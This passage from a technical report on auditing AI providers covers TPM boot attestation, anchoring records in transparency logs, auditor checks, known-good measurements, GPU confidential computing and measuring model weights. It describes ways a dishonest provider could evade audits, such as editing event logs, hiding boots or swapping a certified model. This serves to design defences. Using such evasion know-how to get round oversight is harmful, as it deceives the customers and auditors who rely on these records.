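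A dishonest Bell can issue markers that look fresh, and if verifiers accept a marker for too long, a machine can make a quote in a good state and release it later. If the marker is a witnessed checkpoint, the provider would have to corrupt several organisations to fake the earliest time the quote could have been made. The receipt sets the latest time, and a customer can reject any record whose two limits are more than, say, a minute apart. Sigstore already gets a latest time for software signatures from an outside source, either Rekor or a time-stamping authority.

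### Committing to the record without publishing it

The bundle contains the quote and its signature, the PCR values, the event log, the server identifier, the checkpoint and the public key used in the nonce, and the hash of the previous record. The provider has to set the exact format beforehand, because a different field order gives a different hash. A wrong event log would not match the PCR values.

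An outsider can't guess a whole bundle from its hash because the bundle includes a TPM signature. But a provider may want to hash the parts separately, so that it can show an auditor the quote and hold back the event log. Two identical servers starting the same release can produce identical event logs, so anyone with access to one server's log could recognise the hash of the other's. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) gives the same warning about hashes of fields with few possible values. The provider can prevent this by hashing each part with its own random 32-byte salt.

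Even with a salt, the provider can't swap the bundle later, because finding another salt and bundle with the same hash is infeasible. The provider could still hide a boot by losing the salt, since the entry would stay in the log but nobody could match it to a boot. An auditor should treat an entry that the provider can't open as a missing record, and the provider should deposit an encrypted copy of each bundle and its salts with a second party.

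Even encrypted copies can reveal information through their length. A longer boot event log, for example, might reveal an added card or an unusual start-up. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives every record the same number of fixed-length fields, so that its size reveals nothing about the event. For boot records, the provider can pad the encrypted bundles to a common size.

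### Linking records

Each record contains the hash of the same server's previous record. If the provider deletes record 18, record 19 still refers to it, and an auditor can demand the missing record. The hash is also in the nonce, which the TPM signs, so the provider cannot later change record 19 to hide the deletion.

If the server started once without making a record, the chain still looks complete, so an auditor also has to check the reset count for gaps. As in any hash chain, the newest record is unprotected. A provider could also start two chains from record 18 and show a different one to each auditor. The entries for both would be in the public log, but because the hashes are salted, an auditor couldn't tell from them that both chains belong to the same server. The log's keeper could prevent the split by requiring a pseudonym for each server and refusing a second record with the same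 predecessor. Otherwise, to find the second chain, an auditor needs the openings for every entry the provider submitted.

### What counts as an acknowledgement

The server must not treat a submission as complete merely because the log's computer replied. Beshane built a system that records policy decisions about AI requests and measured the overhead of waiting for storage. In one mode, the program passed the record to the operating system and returned a signed receipt marked as not durable. In the others, it waited until the operating system reported that the record had reached the disk.

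| | Without waiting for the disk | Waiting for the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay | 0.14 ms | 16 ms |
| Records per second | About 27,000 | About 240 |

Beshane ran these tests on one Apple computer with four worker threads. The slower mode would be a serious burden for a busy AI service but not for recording boots, which are rare. If all 1,000 servers restarted together, the last would wait about four seconds at 240 records a second. A boot recorder should stop when a write fails, as Beshane's program does, instead of moving on to the next sequence number, because a gap would later look like a deleted record.

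Saving a record to one disk is still a weak guarantee, because the disk can fail or the operator can restore an older copy. A boot record should count as acknowledged only when the log has returned an inclusion proof and a checkpoint with enough witness signatures. The server should also save the bundle to external storage before submitting the hash. If it submitted the hash first and crashed before saving the bundle, the log would hold a hash that nobody could match to a bundle, and the accident would look like concealment.

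Receipts can last longer than the keys needed to check them. The IETF draft *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026) notes that a time-stamping authority's tokens stay valid if the authority closes in an orderly way, but not if someone steals its key and the certificate is revoked. The draft proposes using a public ledger for dates that do not depend on such a key. A provider with a simpler setup should at least archive the witnesses' public keys and the signing policy with each receipt.

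### Making the receipt a condition of service

A key server can make recording compulsory by withholding the model's key until it gets a receipt. The key broker in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* already requires attestation and could also require a receipt.

Whether this works depends on who owns the model. If a model developer rents servers, the developer can run the broker, and the server operator cannot get around it. If the AI provider owns the model, it can load its own copy without anyone else's approval, so customers need to control something the provider lacks, usually their own data. Their software can withhold prompts until it has checked a receipt for the current boot of the server that will process them.

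A server that is checked only at start-up could also stop recording later. The broker or the customer's software can therefore make each approval expire after a few hours unless the server supplies a newer record.

### When the log is unavailable

A system that fails closed refuses to start a server without a receipt, while one that fails open starts it and records the boot later. NVIDIA's design does not guarantee that the infrastructure operator won't interrupt service, and a mandatory log adds another way for service to stop.

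At Rekor's original availability target of 99.5%, about 60 of the provider's 12,000 restarts a year would fall during an outage if restarts were spread evenly. But restarts often happen together, and a power cut during a log outage could keep all 1,000 servers down. Accepting a receipt from either of two logs would greatly reduce this risk, though auditors would have to read both logs. If each log met the target and their failures were unrelated, both would be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year.

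A late receipt also makes the boot time less certain. Suppose the log is down from 09:00 to 13:00 and server 7 starts at 09:02. The newest checkpoint available for its nonce is from before 09:00, and the receipt arrives after 13:00, so the window in which the boot could have happened grows from ten seconds to more than four hours. In that time the provider could restart the server repeatedly and file only the record it preferred, and the only trace would be a gap in the reset count. The provider could also fake an outage by blocking its own connection to the log.

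Operators of some machines have to accept that risk. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a 2026 presentation from the certificate company DigiCert, Trzupek considers an AI diagnostic model on an MRI scanner. Cutting off the model when a check fails may be desirable in an office, but it can be dangerous while a patient is in the scanner. Trzupek recommends enforcing the check at boot and key release, never during a procedure, and defining a clinically safe reduced mode.

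For an ordinary AI service, failing closed with two logs is better, with leases long enough that running servers can stay up through a typical outage. A service that must fail open should immediately get a timestamp from another party, mark the record as late, and set a deadline after which the server stops. Customers can then decide whether to send sensitive data to a server whose boot has no receipt yet.

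### Recording a fleet every hour

Fuchs and colleagues recommend new evidence after every boot, after a relevant PCR change and after too much time has passed. They consider about one update a minute sufficient for an audit log. At that rate, 1,000 servers would produce 526 million records a year, compared with 8.76 million at one quote an hour. Hourly records are a reasonable compromise if the provider also records every boot separately.

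The provider can build its own hash tree from the hour's records and submit only the root to the public log, instead of submitting each quote.

| | One public entry per quote | One public entry per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Public entries a year | 8.76 million | 8,760 |
| Size at Sigsum's 128 bytes per entry | 1.1 GB | 1.1 MB |
| Most hashes needed to prove one quote | 24 | 24, of which 10 are for the hourly tree |
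| Size of those hashes | 768 bytes | 768 bytes |
| Wait for an outside date | Seconds | Up to an hour, plus seconds |

Using an hourly root reduces how much the public log has to hold and how much monitors have to download. It doesn't shorten the proof, which has to connect the quote to the hourly root and that root to the log's root. Event logs take up far more space than hashes, but the provider needs to keep only one event log per boot. If each were 50 kilobytes, 12,000 boots would need 600 megabytes, compared with 438 gigabytes if the provider stored a copy with every hourly quote.

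*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an August 2026 draft by Mih, specifies a similar arrangement. The producer keeps its entries in a private append-only log and publishes signed checkpoints, each referring to the previous one. It declares a maximum interval between checkpoints, so a witness can detect a missing one. Outsiders learn the log's size and timing but none of its contents, and the producer can add dummy entries if the size is sensitive.

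Batching gives the provider up to an hour to drop or replace a record. If staff notice at 09:40 that server 7 started the wrong kernel at 09:02, they can do so before the 10:00 root goes out. Mih puts the backdating window at the declared interval plus the witnesses' delay. The draft says that producers should add each entry as it arises, because someone who assembles the list at the end of the period can choose what to include without leaving a trace. Outsiders cannot check whether the provider did this within the hour.

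A root also doesn't show whether server 7 is in the batch. One way to expose an omission is to give every enrolled server a fixed place in a tree of 1,024 positions. The provider then has to commit each hour to either a record or a blank in server 7's place, and an auditor can ask for that place in every batch. But the auditor depends on the provider or another holder to produce the entries. Mih adds that such a log cannot prove that the producer has no other log.

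A server that starts at 09:02 can't wait until the 10:00 batch for its model key, so the provider should log each boot individually and batch only the routine quotes. This produces 20,760 public entries a year.

### DigiCert's demonstration

DigiCert has shown a similar sequence with a confidential virtual machine. According to Trzupek's slides, the software generates a first quote and submits it to Rekor. After Rekor confirms the entry, DigiCert issues a certificate tied to the attestation hashes, a key broker releases the model key, and the system writes a further audit entry. The certificate is issued at 11:53:54 and the audit entry is confirmed at 11:53:55. The slides give no times for the quote or the Rekor submission, so they do not show how long the outside log delayed the start.

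The log entry correctly comes before the key, but the slides do not show whether the broker requires the entry before releasing the key. They also omit where the nonce came from, whether Rekor received the quote or a hash, and what happens if Rekor is down. The only measurement visible in the output comes from RTMR0, a register in Intel's TDX. An outsider would need the complete quote, the log entry and the broker's policy to test the claim.

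All of this is the vendor's account of one deployment. DigiCert's *The New Trust Architecture for AI* (2026) goes further and says that every attestation and key release is recorded in a transparency log such as Rekor. But in May, Mitchell's *DigiCert launches AI trust tools for agents & content* (2026) reported that the company's tools for AI models were still in preview. In June, DigiCert announced an independent attestation service with Google Cloud. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* mentions the service's certificates and signatures but no public log. A buyer should ask DigiCert for a log entry from the buyer's own server, and then try to start that server with access to Rekor blocked.

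## Checking a machine from its quote, event log and receipt

An auditor who opens one of the provider's boot records has a quote, an event log, a receipt with its checkpoint, and the salts that connect them to an entry in the public log. The auditor also needs the server's enrolment record, the policy in force on the date of the boot, and the witnesses' public keys. The order of the checks matters because an event log that matches its quote is not evidence about this server if the quote came from another machine.

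Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay describe most of such a procedure for routers, switches and firewalls in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (RFC 9683). They advise against trusting a device that fails any part of it. Their procedure ends with the policy verdict because they had in mind a network's owner checking its own equipment. External anchoring adds the checks on the receipt, the witnesses and the earlier records.

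| Check | What a failure may mean | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The attestation key belongs to the enrolled machine | The quote came from a different machine | Staff replaced a motherboard and did not enrol the new TPM |
| 2. The signature on the quote is valid | Someone forged or altered the quote | A program converted the quote to another format |
| 3. The nonce is the expected one | The quote is an old one | The provider filed the wrong checkpoint with the record |
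| 4. The event log replays to the signed PCR values | Someone edited the log, or it belongs to another boot | The collecting program left out the firmware's last events |
| 5. The events satisfy the policy | The machine started unapproved or unknown software | An update reached the server before it reached the policy |
| 6. The receipt connects the record to the log's root | The provider committed to a different record | The provider supplied the wrong salt |
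| 7. Enough witnesses signed the checkpoint | Other readers may have seen a different history | Some witnesses were offline |
| 8. The record agrees with earlier ones | A boot has no record, or a second chain of records exists | A start-up failed before the server could record it |

A record that fails only the receipt check is still good evidence of one boot. But the provider may have picked it from several records after learning what the auditor wanted to see.

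### Key, signature and nonce

The auditor should take the attestation key from the enrolment entry in the log. A key enclosed with the quote proves little by itself, because a forger can enclose the key that matches a forged signature. Fedorkow and colleagues require two certificates from the manufacturer, one for the device's identity key and one for its attestation key, both with the same serial number. If the certificates' details or signing authorities differ, the machine may be passing on a clean machine's quote, which is known as an Asokan attack.

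The signature on a quote covers the exact bytes the TPM produced, so even a harmless format change invalidates it. The provider should therefore archive each quote in its original form.

To check the nonce, the auditor recomputes it from the values stored with the record and compares the result with the nonce in the quote. In a live check, the verifier also times the reply. Fedorkow and colleagues treat the evidence as stale if the reply takes longer than the policy allows. For a stored record, the auditor can apply a similar limit to the time between the checkpoint in the nonce and the one in the receipt. For server 7, that time was ten seconds.

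### Replaying the event log

Replaying an event log means recalculating the register from the logged measurements and comparing the result with the value the TPM signed. In the toy example, the firmware's measurement is 12, the bootloader's is 25 and the approved kernel's is 40. Suppose server 12 loads a different kernel, with measurement 41, and the provider then edits the log to show 40.

| Component | What the TPM recorded | What the edited log replays to |
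|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 → 63 | 12 → 63 |
| Bootloader | 25 → 88 | 25 → 88 |
| Kernel | 17×88 + 5×41 + 3 = 1,704 → 88 | 17×88 + 5×40 + 3 = 1,699 → 83 |

The signed value is 88 and the log replays to 83, so the auditor rejects the log. The mismatch doesn't show which kernel ran. The auditor could try the measurements of other known kernels in the last position until one gave 88, but this would not identify a kernel nobody had seen before.

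By coincidence, the toy register already held 88 before the kernel's measurement, so a log that omitted the kernel would also pass. A secure hash rules out such coincidences in practice.

An entry's label is easier to change than its measurement. The security engineer Ryan Hurst points out in *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a 2026 post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, that the hash does not cover event types and descriptions. The provider could leave the measurement at 41 and label it with the approved kernel's name, and the log would still replay correctly. An auditor should look up the measurement and ignore the label.

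The same property lets a provider keep some details private by removing descriptions from the log before showing it to an auditor. The provider has to keep every measurement, because the auditor needs all the measurements that went into a register to validate any of them.

Replay also can't reveal a component that nobody measured. *TPMSpy* (2026) describes a tool for checking event logs that records everything passing between a virtual machine and its software TPM, so it can show that a log omits a measurement the TPM received. The tool doesn't need a system's source code, and its developers used it on NixOS, Fedora, Ubuntu and Windows. But the paper acknowledges that a measurement never taken causes no mismatch between the quote and the log. A policy should therefore list the events that a normal boot must contain, such as loading a kernel, as well as those it forbids. This catches a missing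 entry, though not a false measurement.

### Judging the events

A log that replays correctly may still describe a bad boot. If the provider had not changed the 41 or its label, the log would have passed the replay but failed the policy, because 41 is not an approved kernel.

Policies can reasonably differ. Fedorkow and colleagues give the example of a machine that starts from a removable drive, which one administrator may consider a security violation and another an authorised recovery. Some events have no reference value. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) mentions a plug-in storage device that the supplier of the reference values did not anticipate. A customer should ask whether the provider's policy rejects unknown events or ignores them, because a policy that ignores them may miss malicious software that nobody has listed yet.

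The framework is the consortium's general guide to designing attestation systems. Part 1 defines the requirements and the roles, which are the same as in the RATS architecture, and the draft Part 2 covers how to arrange those roles. Part 1 recommends judging components in the order they depend on each other. It also requires someone outside the machine to vouch for the roots of trust, such as the first code and the TPM.

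In the draft Part 2, the verifier first authenticates all its inputs, then converts them to a common format, compares them, and protects the result it sends to the relying party. The inputs include the reference values as well as the quote. If a verifier checks the TPM's signature but loads its list of approved measurements from an unprotected file, an attacker can edit the file.

The Trusted Computing Group also suggests grouping the inputs by period, so that another verifier can repeat an old decision with the same evidence and reference values. A verifier can also search the resulting series of states for inconsistencies in a machine's behaviour over time. The reset count is the simplest value to compare for the provider's servers.

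### Finding a missing boot

Suppose server 12's quotes in May include these two, both anchored in the public log:

| Time of quote | Reset count |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 13:00 | 41 |
| Thursday, 14:30 | 43 |

If every boot should leave a record, the number of records missing between two others is the later boot count minus the earlier one, minus one. Here, 43 − 41 − 1 = 1, so one record is missing. The second quote covers the boot that brought the count to 43, but no record covers the boot that brought it to 42. The auditor knows that this boot took place within those 90 minutes, but not what it ran.

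The explanation may be innocent. The power may have failed before the program that makes the boot record started. A firmware update often restarts a machine before the operating system has loaded, and firmware may restart it again after changing the memory settings. A technician may have opened the setup menu and restarted from there. The TPM counts each of these resets, but each happens before the recording program can run.

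Other evidence can support such an explanation. After a firmware update, PCR 0 should have a new value, and other servers of the same model should show the same extra reset. A single server with unchanged PCRs and an unexplained gap deserves closer attention. The provider can also file a notice of maintenance before the work begins, which is more convincing than an explanation given afterwards.

None of this proves what the missing boot ran, and a provider could use a real update to hide one. If one in a hundred of its 12,000 restarts a year left a gap, the auditor would have 120 to examine. If the auditor accepted them all as routine, the provider could easily hide another. The provider's own staff can find gaps early by running tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)* on the server to read the count. An auditor still needs the count from a signed quote, because the operator could edit the command's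 output.

### Silent and unregistered machines

A gap appears only when a later quote arrives. If server 12 restarts into the prompt-copying kernel, bringing its count to 44, and never submits another quote, the public record ends at 43. That record looks the same as one from a server that is still running from its last approved boot or has been switched off.

A machine that the provider never registered leaves even less evidence, because it has no log entries and so no sequence of counts in which a gap could appear. The provider could run altered software on 40 such machines while all the records of its 1,000 registered servers passed every check.

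Scheduled reports let the auditor detect a server that stops reporting. If every registered server must submit a quote each hour, with five minutes' grace, the auditor will know within 65 minutes of server 12's last report that it has stopped. When the server reports again, its count shows how many times it restarted. A provider that has retired a server should file a retirement record and be ready to show the auditor the machine.

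The Trusted Computing Group calls this arrangement the periodic recheck model and notes that the interval determines how long a change can go undetected, and that shorter intervals require more computation. In a recheck, the machine may resend evidence collected earlier, so the provider's schedule should require a new quote with a recent checkpoint in its nonce. In the group's subscription model, a machine sends new evidence when its state changes, for example when it enters debug mode. This can reveal a change sooner, but a compromised machine may not report it, so a missed deadline for a scheduled quote is a more dependable warning.

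Reports that arrive on time can still miss an attack on a running kernel, because the PCRs hold the measurements from start-up. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) combines TPM measurements with tools that inspect the running system, including one that re-examines the kernel for signs of tampering. The paper reports a performance overhead of about 1.3% for its attestation. A provider that restarts its servers only once a month has good reason to consider a similar approach.

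An inventory can help detect unregistered machines. Keylime's developers suggest a database that links each machine's name to its keys, which the system checks before admitting a machine. This keeps outside machines out of the provider's fleet, but the provider could leave its own machines off the list. An auditor therefore needs a second source, such as the manufacturer's delivery records. RFC 9683 requires each device's certificates to include its serial number, so if servers followed the same rule, the auditor could match deliveries to enrolments. If a provider had received 1,040 servers and enrolled 1,000, it would have to account for the other 40.

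Delivery records don't cover machines that are rented, second-hand or bought through another company. Customers can still refuse to send data to unregistered keys, but a registered server could pass the data on if its approved software allowed it.

### Knowing which measurements are good

All these checks assume that the auditor knows which measurements to accept. In the toy example, approving the number 40 is easy because there is only one kernel. On real servers, knowing what to accept is the hardest part. According to Hurst, who has worked on firmware transparency at Google, no public database of known-good TPM measurements has ever existed.

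One reason is the number of combinations. Hurst imagines a fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initial disks (small temporary file systems Linux loads while starting). One hardware model then has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations, and five models have 360. Differences in the kernel's command line can make the number practically unlimited.

The multiplication somewhat overstates the problem, because a verifier can compare registers one at a time. If the firmware and bootloader each have their own register, and the kernel and initial disk share a third, one model needs only 3 + 2 + 12 = 17 values. Changes in the order of events are a harder problem. Hurst says drivers and attached devices may start in a different order on identical machines running the same software. Five drivers that could load in any order would produce 120 possible values for a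 single register.

In RFC 9683, Fedorkow and colleagues are more optimistic about early start-up. They describe it as a known sequence that runs once, so the firmware's supplier should have a single good value for each relevant register. They are writing about network equipment, which one company typically ships as a complete package. Hurst's account fits AI servers better, because their firmware, cards and operating systems come from many suppliers and change at different times.

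Many firmware measurements are also hard for outsiders to interpret. Hurst reports that the log often gives only a memory address and a size for a piece of firmware. Intel discloses some of its measurement methods only under a confidentiality agreement, and Dell puts configuration data into PCR 6 in formats it has not documented. An auditor can see that such a value has changed but may be unable to find out why.

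Organisations therefore copy their reference values from a machine they believe to be clean. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the provider's list could buy one server of each model, install the manufacturer's firmware and make a separate list. For Hurst's example fleet, that would take five servers and a new round of measurements after every firmware update. Comparing the two lists would expose measurements of altered firmware in the provider's list, unless the manufacturer had shipped the same alteration to both the provider and the auditor.

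### Four ways to judge a boot

Hurst describes four strategies, in decreasing order of assurance and running cost. The table shows how each would treat server 12's boot with kernel 41, assuming the approved boot gives a PCR value of 83.

| Strategy | What the verifier accepts | Result for kernel 41 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | PCR values on a fixed list | Rejected, because 88 is not on the list | Every update needs new values |
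| Event policy | Logs whose events satisfy a set of rules | Rejected, because 41 is not an approved kernel | The verifier must understand each manufacturer's log format |
| Signed baseline | PCR values that a trusted key has signed | Accepted if the key's holder has signed 88 | The key's holder decides what is good |
| Identity only | Any known TPM | Accepted | The software is never checked |

Exact matching works when one image always gives the same measurement. Hurst gives AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel SGX, which run programs in protected environments, as examples. It can also work for the launch measurement of a confidential virtual machine if the machine's firmware and configuration are fixed. An exact list for a complete server needs constant maintenance. Thomas and colleagues object for the same reason to summarising a whole system in one opaque value, which becomes unmanageable when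 people update the system's components separately.

An event policy works better because it checks each component separately. In Hurst's example, if each hardware model has its own three firmware versions and all models share the other software, 24 entries (15 for firmware and nine for the rest) cover all 360 combinations. Adding a kernel means adding one entry. The policy can also ignore differences in event order that don't affect security. Hurst says that Intel, Google and Microsoft all check properties of the event log in their attestation services instead of comparing exact PCR values.

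With a signed baseline, a security team signs new PCR values after each update, and verifiers need only the team's public key. The same technique can protect a disk key, so that an approved update doesn't lock the owner out. Signed baselines are convenient inside one company, but a provider that held the signing key could approve the prompt-copying kernel and every check would pass. An outsider would need the signed baselines in a public log, and would still have to find out what software they represented.

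An identity check may be enough to keep unknown machines off a network. But it can't support a promise about stored prompts, because the same TPM identifies the server whichever kernel the server boots.

Hurst expects most organisations to combine the strategies. An AI provider could use exact matching for the confidential virtual machine that handles prompts and an event policy for the physical server it runs on. A signed baseline for the server would be easier to maintain, but customers would have less reason to trust the result.

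A machine can also prove its state without sending evidence to a verifier, through what the Trusted Computing Group calls implicit attestation. The machine can use a particular key only in an approved state, so using the key successfully proves that it is in that state. Someone must vouch that the key has this restriction. Implicit attestation also leaves no event log for an auditor, so a provider that relied on it would still need to make and anchor a quote at each boot.

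### Published reference values

Manufacturers could spare their customers much of this work by publishing the measurements themselves. They could use existing standard formats called reference integrity manifests, which are signed descriptions of what a verifier should expect to find.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TCG manifests | Expected firmware measurements for PCs, servers and components | PC version 1.1 dates from April 2024 |
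| CoRIM | Reference values and endorsements from several suppliers, in a compact binary format | IETF draft, under final review by its working group in November 2026 |
| RFC 9683 | How network devices use signed reference values and TPM quotes | Published, for information only |

A TCG manifest for a PC contains a signed base file and at least one supporting file. According to the US National Security Agency's *TCG PC Client RIM*, the supporting file can be an event log or a list of PCR values, so it can be used for either an event policy or an exact match. The Trusted Computing Group's newer *TCG Platform Requirements for Certificates and RIMs (PRCR)* extends the group's rules for suppliers from PCs to servers and components. It also covers platform certificates, which describe a machine's hardware so that a buyer can check whether anyone changed the machine in transit.

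*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRIM, a file format designed for products whose parts come from different companies. Ideally, the company that knows a component best supplies its reference values. A CoRIM file can describe states to reject as well as states to accept. It can also set a minimum security version, so a newer release passes without a new entry if the evidence includes a version number.

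Alternatively, the server's maker can copy its suppliers' values into one manifest and sign it. Verifiers then need to trust only one signer, but the maker may have to issue a new manifest whenever any supplier updates a component. In either case, a new manifest doesn't automatically cancel the old one, since some machines may legitimately still run the earlier version. The Trusted Computing Group recommends being able to revoke manifests individually, because revoking the signing certificate would also invalidate every other manifest signed with that key. A verifier that never checks for revocations could keep accepting vulnerable firmware for years.

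Tool support for the formats is still incomplete. The NSA's *RIM Tool* handles both TCG manifests and CoRIM files, but HIRS, a related program that checks machines, so far reads only the TCG manifests for PCs. The larger obstacle is that manufacturers don't have to publish anything, and Hurst says most do not. RFC 9683 says software suppliers must provide signed reference values, but it lists this among its simplifying assumptions and can't force server manufacturers to comply.

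Hurst proposes a public transparency log for reference values. Manufacturers would submit signed measurements for each release, verifiers would accept only values in the log, and monitors would look for inconsistencies. If a manufacturer signed a special firmware build for one customer, everyone could see the entry. The log would expose selective or backdated lists of approved firmware, as a release log does for the provider's own software.

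A public log would not establish that the firmware is safe. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that an insider may alter code before the manufacturer signs it, and the log would then record the measurement of a compromised release. Outsiders would need the source code and a reproducible build to check the firmware itself, and server manufacturers rarely provide either.

Hurst considers signed measurements from firmware manufacturers the most valuable missing piece, because a log is of little use without entries. He also wants published measurements from operating-system suppliers, a common library for reading different manufacturers' event logs, and simple services that check a quote on request. As of April 2026, he found none of these operating at scale. An AI provider can publish reference values for the software it builds, but for most of the firmware beneath it, auditors must still rely on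 measurements that they or the provider have collected.

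## Covering GPUs, model files and agent activity

Even with a complete list of known-good firmware, an auditor could not tell which AI model a server runs. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, which a program reads from files after start-up. Server 7 can boot the approved kernel at 09:02, submit its record, and load any weights at 09:05 without changing the registers that hold the boot record. The host's boot record doesn't cover the GPUs either.

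*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a provider that has one model certified and then deploys another, leaving users no way to tell. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published the article with the start-up Mithril Security. Suppose an auditor tested model A in June and approved it for use in a hospital. To check in October whether the provider deployed A, the auditor needs several measurements beyond the host's boot record.

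| What | Who measures it | Where the measurement is stored | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's firmware and kernel | The host's start-up code | The physical TPM's PCRs | The physical TPM's |
| Virtual machine's initial memory | The processor | The launch measurement | The processor's |
| Virtual machine's kernel and programs | The virtual machine's start-up code | The virtual TPM's PCRs | The virtual TPM's |
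| GPU's firmware and settings | The GPU | The GPU's report | The GPU's |
| Container, weights and system prompt | An approved program in the virtual machine | A spare PCR in the virtual TPM | The virtual TPM's |
| Traffic between GPUs | Nobody | Nowhere | Nobody's |

A container packages a program with the files it needs. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a provider gives a model before any customer's request.

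### The GPU's start-up and report

NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. NVIDIA has published few details of how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design by intercepting the driver's messages and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, which runs the GPU's driver. By their account, the GPU starts as follows:

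1. A small security processor on the GPU goes through its own secure boot.
2. The driver sends it more firmware, and it checks NVIDIA's signatures before running any of it.
3. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive the keys that will protect the traffic between them.
4. The GPU's main control program starts and takes the driver's commands over the protected channel.

The GPU can then sign a report on its own state. Each chip has a unique identity key burned in at the factory, and the GPU signs with an attestation key derived from identities in the silicon. The report contains 64 measurement records, which a verifier compares with reference manifests that NVIDIA publishes. Most manufacturers publish no such manifests for ordinary server firmware, so an auditor can check the GPU more easily.

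Matching values show that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released, but most of that firmware is closed, so outsiders can't examine what it does. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two processors inside the GPU produces the report, because a talk about the design and NVIDIA's patents name different ones. They consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Still, the uncertainty shows how much an auditor has to take on trust from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs the firmware and publishes the values for checking it.

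The GPU's report does not cover the model or the programs that the virtual machine later sends to the GPU. The report also depends on the virtual machine's record. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine fully controls the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

The two reports must also describe the same computer. Whoever controls the host can detach a GPU or reassign it to another virtual machine, and could try to answer a request with a report from a clean GPU elsewhere. The approved software in the virtual machine should therefore request the GPU's report itself, with a fresh nonce, from the GPU at the other end of its protected channel. It should send the model only after the report passes verification.

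*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that combines these checks for machines with untrusted owners. A key server releases the disk's decryption key only if the virtual machine's boot measurements match the expected values. NVIDIA's attestation tool then confirms that every attached GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. Each machine repeats its attestation about every 72 minutes. Later requests must also come from the same IP address, but this is a weak way to identify a machine because an owner can put a different one behind the same address. An attestation key is a better identifier.

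### Traffic to and between GPUs

A large model often needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection that NVIDIA calls NVLink. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 encrypt traffic to and from the processor, but not traffic over NVLink. An auditor checking a server with eight H100s must therefore rely on the machine's physical security to protect the traffic between them, even if all eight attestation reports pass every check. Gu and colleagues tested a single H100 because their server did not support the confidential mode across several GPUs at the time.

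NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead on a server with eight B200 GPUs by running each workload with the protection on and off.

| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
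| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The overhead is too small to justify a provider leaving the protection off when serving a model, at least on this hardware. Loading is slower, because each GPU receives encrypted data at only about 10 gigabytes a second, but a 140-gigabyte model would still reach a single GPU in about 14 seconds. Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure and did not time attestation or virtual machine startup.

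Encryption keeps the operator from reading or altering the traffic but leaves no record of what the GPUs exchanged. The auditor infers from the measurements of the software at each end that the traffic was legitimate.

### Tying the virtual TPM to the processor

A dishonest host could pair a confidential virtual machine's approved firmware with a virtual TPM that the host controls outside the protected memory, then fill that TPM's registers with approved values. The processor's report and the TPM's quote would each pass if checked separately.

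To prevent this, the system has to put the virtual TPM's key into the processor's report. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX reports both have a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill before the processor signs the report.

1. The virtual TPM runs inside the protected memory, and its code is part of the launch measurement.
2. It creates an attestation key and places a hash of the public key in the report's free field.
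3. The processor signs the report, which now contains both the launch measurement and the key's hash.
4. The verifier checks that the launch measurement belongs to approved firmware with an approved virtual TPM.
5. The verifier hashes the key that signed the quote and compares the result with the field.

The host's own virtual TPM fails the last check because no report from an approved virtual machine contains its key. If the host instead runs that TPM in a second confidential virtual machine, the key appears in a genuine report but the launch measurement is wrong.

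AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) documents a program that checks AI agents' requests to outside tools. When the program runs in a confidential virtual machine on AMD or Intel hardware, it puts a hash of its own code, rules and settings into the processor's report, and AgenTrust rates the resulting assurance as high. With only a TPM or an ordinary virtual TPM, AgenTrust rates the assurance as medium.

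After checking the GPU's report, the approved software can extend the report's hash into one of the virtual TPM's registers, so that a single quote covers both the virtual machine and the GPU. The provider would then add the processor's and GPU's reports to the bundle whose hash it already logs at each boot.

### Measuring the model after boot

Before loading a model, a program can hash the weights and extend the result into a register, as the firmware did with the bootloader. The verifier accepts this measurement only if the boot record shows that the loading program is approved.

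The toy hash function from the boot example shows the effect. Suppose the measurements are 20 for the container, 52 for model A's weights, 53 for model B's weights, and 9 for the system prompt. A spare register starts at 0.

| | Server with model A | Server with model B |
|---|---|---|
| Boot register after the kernel | 83 | 83 |
| Spare register after the container | 2 | 2 |
| Spare register after the weights | 95 | 100 |
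| Spare register after the system prompt | 47 | 31 |

The boot register holds the same value on both servers, while the spare register ends at 47 with model A and 31 with model B. The auditor can calculate 47 from the audited files in June and look for it in October's quotes.

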